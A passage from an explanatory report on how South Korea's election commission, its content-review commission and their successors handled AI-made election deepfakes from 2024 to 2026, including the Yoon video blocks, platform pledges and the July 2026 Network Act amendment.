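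These accounts are compatible if the original posts disappeared quickly while copies stayed up elsewhere. The eight groups' appeal to 11 operators in April suggests that some copies were still up, and the groups' own reposts added more. The KCSC probably reduced the video's reach on the largest platforms without removing it from the internet. The block also brought the clip a good deal of news coverage in South Korea and abroad.

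Before the election, the KCSC also restricted content or imposed other sanctions in response to complaints from People Power Party members about unfavourable reports, according to Freedom House, which does not say how many of these actions were removals. In January, the commission ordered Korean internet providers to block 37 videos on the YouTube channel of a reporter for Voice of Seoul, an online outlet critical of the government. The videos documented how often President Yoon arrived late for work and, like the confession video, embarrassed him. The commission cited national security, and Freedom House does not describe the videos as AI-made or as campaign material.

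No KCSC removal of an AI-made election item in early 2024 seems to have become public, but that is weak evidence that none happened. The KCSC publishes how many sites and pages it blocks in each category but does not list them. A quiet request to delete an obscure clip about a local candidate would have left little trace, whereas the confession video is well known because the police, the president's office and the critics all talked about it.

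### The blocks of February 2025

A year later the KCSC used the social disorder ground against two more videos of Yoon. By then the National Assembly had impeached Yoon for declaring martial law in December 2024, and the Constitutional Court was deciding whether to remove him from office. On 15 February 2025, demonstrators in Gwangju who supported his removal watched a video with the faces of Yoon and his wife, Kim Keon-hee, superimposed on it.

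The president's office called the video a serious attack on the couple's dignity and an insult to the head of state. The office then filed a police complaint against two YouTube channel operators under a law on sexual crimes, according to The Korea Times' *Presidential office files complaint against YouTubers over deepfake video of Yoon* (2025). One allegedly showed the video at the rally, and the other allegedly posted it.

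YouTube blocked videos of the couple in South Korea before the KCSC acted. By 17 February, people there who tried to play them saw a notice that they were unavailable in the country because of a legal complaint, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC Initiates Rapid Review Process for Deepfake Videos of President Yoon*. A Google Korea representative said the company takes down content it thinks may break local law, regardless of YouTube's own policies. The KCSC opened a rapid review on 17 February, which it could have dropped if the videos had disappeared before the meeting.

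It met on 18 February and blocked two videos for "causing social disorder". Both were satire, according to Open Net Korea's *[Joint Statement] Condemns the KCSC for which censors satire contents* (2025). One was an animation of Yoon and Kim in jail, made with composite images of their faces. The other combined edited real footage with invented scenes of Yoon drinking beer and smoking, and had him confess to being a monster destroying liberal democracy. It is unclear whether either was the video from Gwangju, since an animation of a couple in jail does not obviously fit a complaint about a sexual offence.

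Like the 2024 clip, the second video had a mock confession and used real footage, but it also carried a notice that it was AI-generated and not real. The KCSC blocked it anyway. The signatories argued that the commission was treating the president as if he were the state, and that a clause this vague was probably unconstitutional. This time the KCSC also could not cite an upcoming election, since no national vote was scheduled for more than a year. The presidential election of June 2025 was held only because the court removed Yoon in April.

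## How far did the two commissions work together?

The KCSC and the NEC do not appear to have announced any agreement, hotline or joint meeting on election deepfakes before the April 2024 vote, and there is no public example of one commission passing such a case to the other. Officials may still have talked informally. Both commissions acted against online content in the same weeks, but that is not evidence of coordination. They applied different laws to the video of President Yoon and reached different conclusions, and news reports of the block do not mention the KCSC asking for the NEC's opinion first.

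The two commissions' dealings with other organizations are better documented than their dealings with each other. The Seoul police brought the KCSC its best-known case, and the NEC sent its deletion requests directly to platforms.

### Seats on each other's committees

Election law created a formal link between the two commissions by having each nominate a member of the other's committee on election coverage. The KCSC followed this rule when it formed the broadcast committee for the 2022 local elections, according to Cha's *Broadcasting Review Committee Forms Election Broadcast Review Subcommittee*.

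Election officials staff the online committee's secretariat. Under Article 8-5 of the Public Official Election Act (Korea Legislation Research Institute translation), the committee can ask other agencies for data or opinions. It could have asked the KCSC about a suspicious clip, but only while judging whether a news site's coverage was fair.

The NEC could also have used its general right to ask public institutions for help, for example when a foreign platform ignored a deletion request. The KCSC had long experience getting foreign pages blocked, but there is no public sign that the NEC asked for its help.

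### What the companies promised

On 26 February 2024, three days after the KCSC's decision on the Yoon video, Google Korea, Meta, TikTok, Naver, Kakao and SK Communications said they would form a voluntary council with other members of their trade body, the Korea Internet Corporations Association. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Big Tech Companies Including Nekao Form Voluntary Council to Counter Election Deepfakes* (2024), they promised to reduce the risks from "malicious election deepfakes", discuss how to stop them spreading and consult outside experts. The announcement did not mention any public authority as a member.

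The companies targeted content that someone had maliciously created or edited to influence an election, a different target from the law's. A recording edited without AI might fit their description, although Article 82-8 would not cover it. A supporter's flattering deepfake of a candidate would be illegal but hardly malicious.

Three Korean companies, Naver, Kakao and SK Communications, adopted a joint declaration on 8 March. They pledged to detect malicious election deepfakes and act promptly, publish their policies, exchange information and raise public awareness, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nakao Adopts Joint Declaration to Prevent Malicious Election Deepfakes*. For the big technology companies, the association pointed to policies already announced under the Munich agreement, an international industry pledge of February 2024. The declaration therefore contained no new commitment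 from TikTok or Meta, on whose services the Yoon video had spread.

A week later, on 15 March, the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), a self-regulatory body for Korean portals and chatbot companies, described a more direct link with the NEC. KISO (2024) said it planned to work with the NEC and act quickly against deepfakes carrying false information, once they had been clearly confirmed. It also promised to cooperate closely with "relevant agencies" over illegal posts, but did not name the KCSC. KISO's committee on new technology would collect cases and survey users before deciding on further measures. The vote was less than four weeks away, so the survey probably came too late to affect the campaign.

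Some of the companies had already taken steps. Naver had added a section for election falsehoods and deepfakes to its reporting page, and it showed warnings to people who uploaded videos to its blogs and forums or searched for deepfake-related terms. Kakao had introduced an invisible watermark for its image generator, Karlo, and SK Communications was restricting the use of leading politicians' names in its own image tool. The watermark and the name restriction could affect only pictures made with those two tools. Naver was also researching detection software as a medium- to long-term goal.

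Naver's reporting page was probably the most useful of these measures, because it gave voters somewhere to send suspicious posts. The number of reports it received is not public, and there is no clear public record of what the council did after 8 March.

### The ministers' meeting

Prime Minister Han Duck-soo called ministers and agency heads together on 28 March, when the official campaign period began. The interior, justice and foreign ministers attended, as did the national police chief and senior officials responsible for education, science, defence, culture and the postal service. The government's attendance list includes nobody from the NEC, the KCSC or the Korea Communications Commission. The NEC's absence is unsurprising because it is constitutionally separate from the government.

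Most of the agenda was about running the vote. The NEC was introducing a hand check of every ballot paper, which required more staff, and the police agreed to escort early votes sent by post all the way to local election commissions. The interior ministry had connected its election situation room with the NEC's to keep track of staff and facilities, not online content.

The justice ministry and the police had strengthened their plans for election crime, partly because of the new deepfake ban, and prosecutors and police were on call around the clock. This gave the authorities a way to pursue the people behind a video, but it did not settle which commission should get the video taken down.

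### One video and two routes

Suppose that on 25 March 2024 an anonymous account on a foreign platform posted a realistic AI video of a National Assembly candidate admitting to taking bribes. In the caption, the account told people to vote for someone else, and the video had no label.

The NEC could have acted under Article 82-8. The missing label and the truth of the confession would not have affected this, because the ban also covers labelled and truthful deepfakes. Open Net has complained about that breadth. One of the NEC's monitors could have found the video, or the candidate could have reported it.

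Time would have been the main difficulty. In the data that Jung Heeyong released, overseas platforms took an average of 13.6 days to act on a request. At that rate, if the NEC had sent its request on 26 March, the video would have come down on 8 or 9 April, after early voting on 5 and 6 April. The average covers every kind of violation over four elections, so a platform might have acted faster on an obvious fake of a candidate.

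The KCSC could have taken up the same video after a complaint, either as illegal content or on the ground of social disorder. In February it had decided on the Yoon video within two days of the police letter. But it might not have called an emergency meeting for a little-known candidate, and even if it had decided quickly, a company abroad might still have been slow to respond.

The two routes were independent. The candidate could have tried both, and the platform could then have received two requests under different laws, with different deadlines for objecting. Each commission might also have left the case to the other, since no known procedure gave either the lead.

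Small changes to the video would have left only one commission able to act. If it had shown the candidate greeting shoppers on a market visit that never happened, the NEC could still have treated it as an illegal campaign deepfake, but the KCSC would have struggled to explain how it threatened social order. A video of a bank's chief executive announcing the bank's collapse, with no mention of the election, would have fallen to the KCSC because election law would not have applied.

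Article 82-8 would probably not have covered a video spliced to make a candidate appear to confess, but the NEC can also request the removal of posts that break other parts of the Act, including the rules against false statements about candidates. Both commissions might therefore have been able to act against such a video. Yoon was not standing for election, which helps to explain why only the KCSC dealt with the video of him.

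A referral procedure could have reduced duplication and made it clear to complainants where to go, but it would also have carried a risk for free speech. The NEC must leave a post alone if it breaks no election law. If NEC staff had routinely passed such posts to the KCSC, the KCSC would have applied a much vaguer rule to decide whether they stayed online. It would have been safer for the KCSC to ask the NEC for an opinion before acting on political content, though it could still have disregarded the answer.

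### Coordination in 2025 and 2026

The NEC's work with Korean companies became more concrete before the June 2025 presidential election. On 11 April, NEC officials met staff from Naver, Kakao, Nate and several online communities and chatbot companies at KISO's office in Seoul. The officials went through real violations of the deepfake ban and asked the companies to comply with deletion requests, which KISO promised to support.

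KISO also applied a rule that sent some complaints to the NEC. Under the Network Act, people who say a post violates their rights can ask a site to take it down temporarily. Until polling day, when a candidate made such a request about an election-related post, KISO's members would tell the candidate to report it to the NEC instead, and would then follow the NEC's decision. This spared companies from judging political disputes and made it harder for candidates to have criticism hidden simply by complaining.

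KISO named only Korean companies as taking part in the meeting. Meta, X and YouTube hosted about 89% of the illegal election posts still online in Jung's data. The meeting therefore did little about posts on those platforms, where the NEC most needed help.

For the June 2026 local elections, the government began earlier and put one agency in charge. The police had been running a task force on false information since October 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. On 26 February 2026, the government chose the Broadcasting, Media and Communications Commission, successor to the Korea Communications Commission, to lead coordination against false information and AI misuse in the elections, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced measures to address government response to fake news* (2026).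 The new commission was also to support fact-checking through a new transparency centre.

Prime Minister Kim Min-seok met ministers on 14 April, 50 days before the vote. The government held the meeting more than a month earlier than usual because of AI-made false news. This time the head of the media commission's secretariat attended, and the commission promised to work with large platforms to find and block false news early. Prosecutors, who had a team of 596 for election crime, were to work with the police and the NEC. The official attendance list still included nobody from the NEC or the body that had replaced the KCSC.

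By the working-level meeting of 28 May, the NEC was giving the interior ministry its count of deletion requests. Officials could look at it alongside police figures, which showed 921 people apprehended for spreading false or malicious claims, 550 more than at the time of the April meeting. The Asia Business Daily reported that the media commission planned to run a council with platforms until the election ended so that they would delete or block false news quickly. Unlike the companies' council of 2024, this one involved a public authority. Sharing totals is still limited cooperation, and the newspaper's report does not describe the NEC and the KCSC's successor exchanging individual cases.

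### The KCSC's successor and the rules of July 2026

The Broadcasting Media Communications Deliberation Committee replaced the KCSC in October 2025, in the same reorganisation that created the new media commission. The commission regulates the sector, while the committee reviews content. The two are easy to confuse because English reports translate their names in several ways and sometimes keep the old ones.

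The new committee kept much of the KCSC's work. In March 2026 it approved the broadcast committee for the local elections, again with a place for an NEC nominee (Digital Today, 2026). One of the nine members, Won Jun-hee, had served on the South Gyeongsang election commission and was probably the NEC's choice. The deliberation committee still issues correction requests, which it used in August 2026 to block 64 sites that generated AI pornography, some of it from photographs of real people, according to Edaily's *실제 인물 사진으로 성적 딥페이크까지…AI 음란물 생성 사이트 64건 차단* (2026).

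Platforms are now mainly responsible for judging false information. An amendment to the Network Act took effect on 7 July 2026, about five weeks after the local elections. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it applies to social networks, online communities and video-sharing services that averaged at least one million daily users in the last three months of the previous year. These companies must set their own policies on illegal and false information, handle complaints and publish reports.

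A complainant must identify the post, explain why it is false, and provide evidence, a name and contact details. The platform then checks the claim and can delete the post, block it or act against the account. Either side can appeal to the platform within six months, then seek mediation and finally go to court. Private chats are exempt, but open chatrooms may be covered, according to Lee's *It's Not Online Pre-Censorship* (2026).

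Ryu Shin-hwan, a member of the media commission, said on a programme on the government channel KTV, which Lee's newspaper used as its source, that reviewing false and manipulated information was outside the deliberation committee's scope. If the committee follows that strictly, it should be harder to block a video like the Yoon confession merely because viewers might believe it. But Ryu's reported remarks did not cover social disorder, the ground on which the KCSC had blocked that video, and the committee can still act against content that is illegal for other reasons.

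The amendment also allows courts to award up to five times the proven damage against people who knowingly spread false information to cause harm or make an unjust gain. These damages apply only to posters who earn money from their content and have at least 100,000 subscribers or an average of 100,000 monthly views. The media commission can fine commercial posters up to 1 billion won, but only if they repeatedly spread material that a court has already found illegal or false in a final judgment.

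The anonymous account in the hypothetical case would probably escape both penalties, and a final judgment would come long after the vote. The candidate would gain a standard way to complain to a large platform, but the new rules do not replace the NEC's deletion requests or the ban on campaign deepfakes. If a platform left a video up because it judged the video true under its own policy, it would still have to delete it if the NEC found that it was an illegal deepfake.
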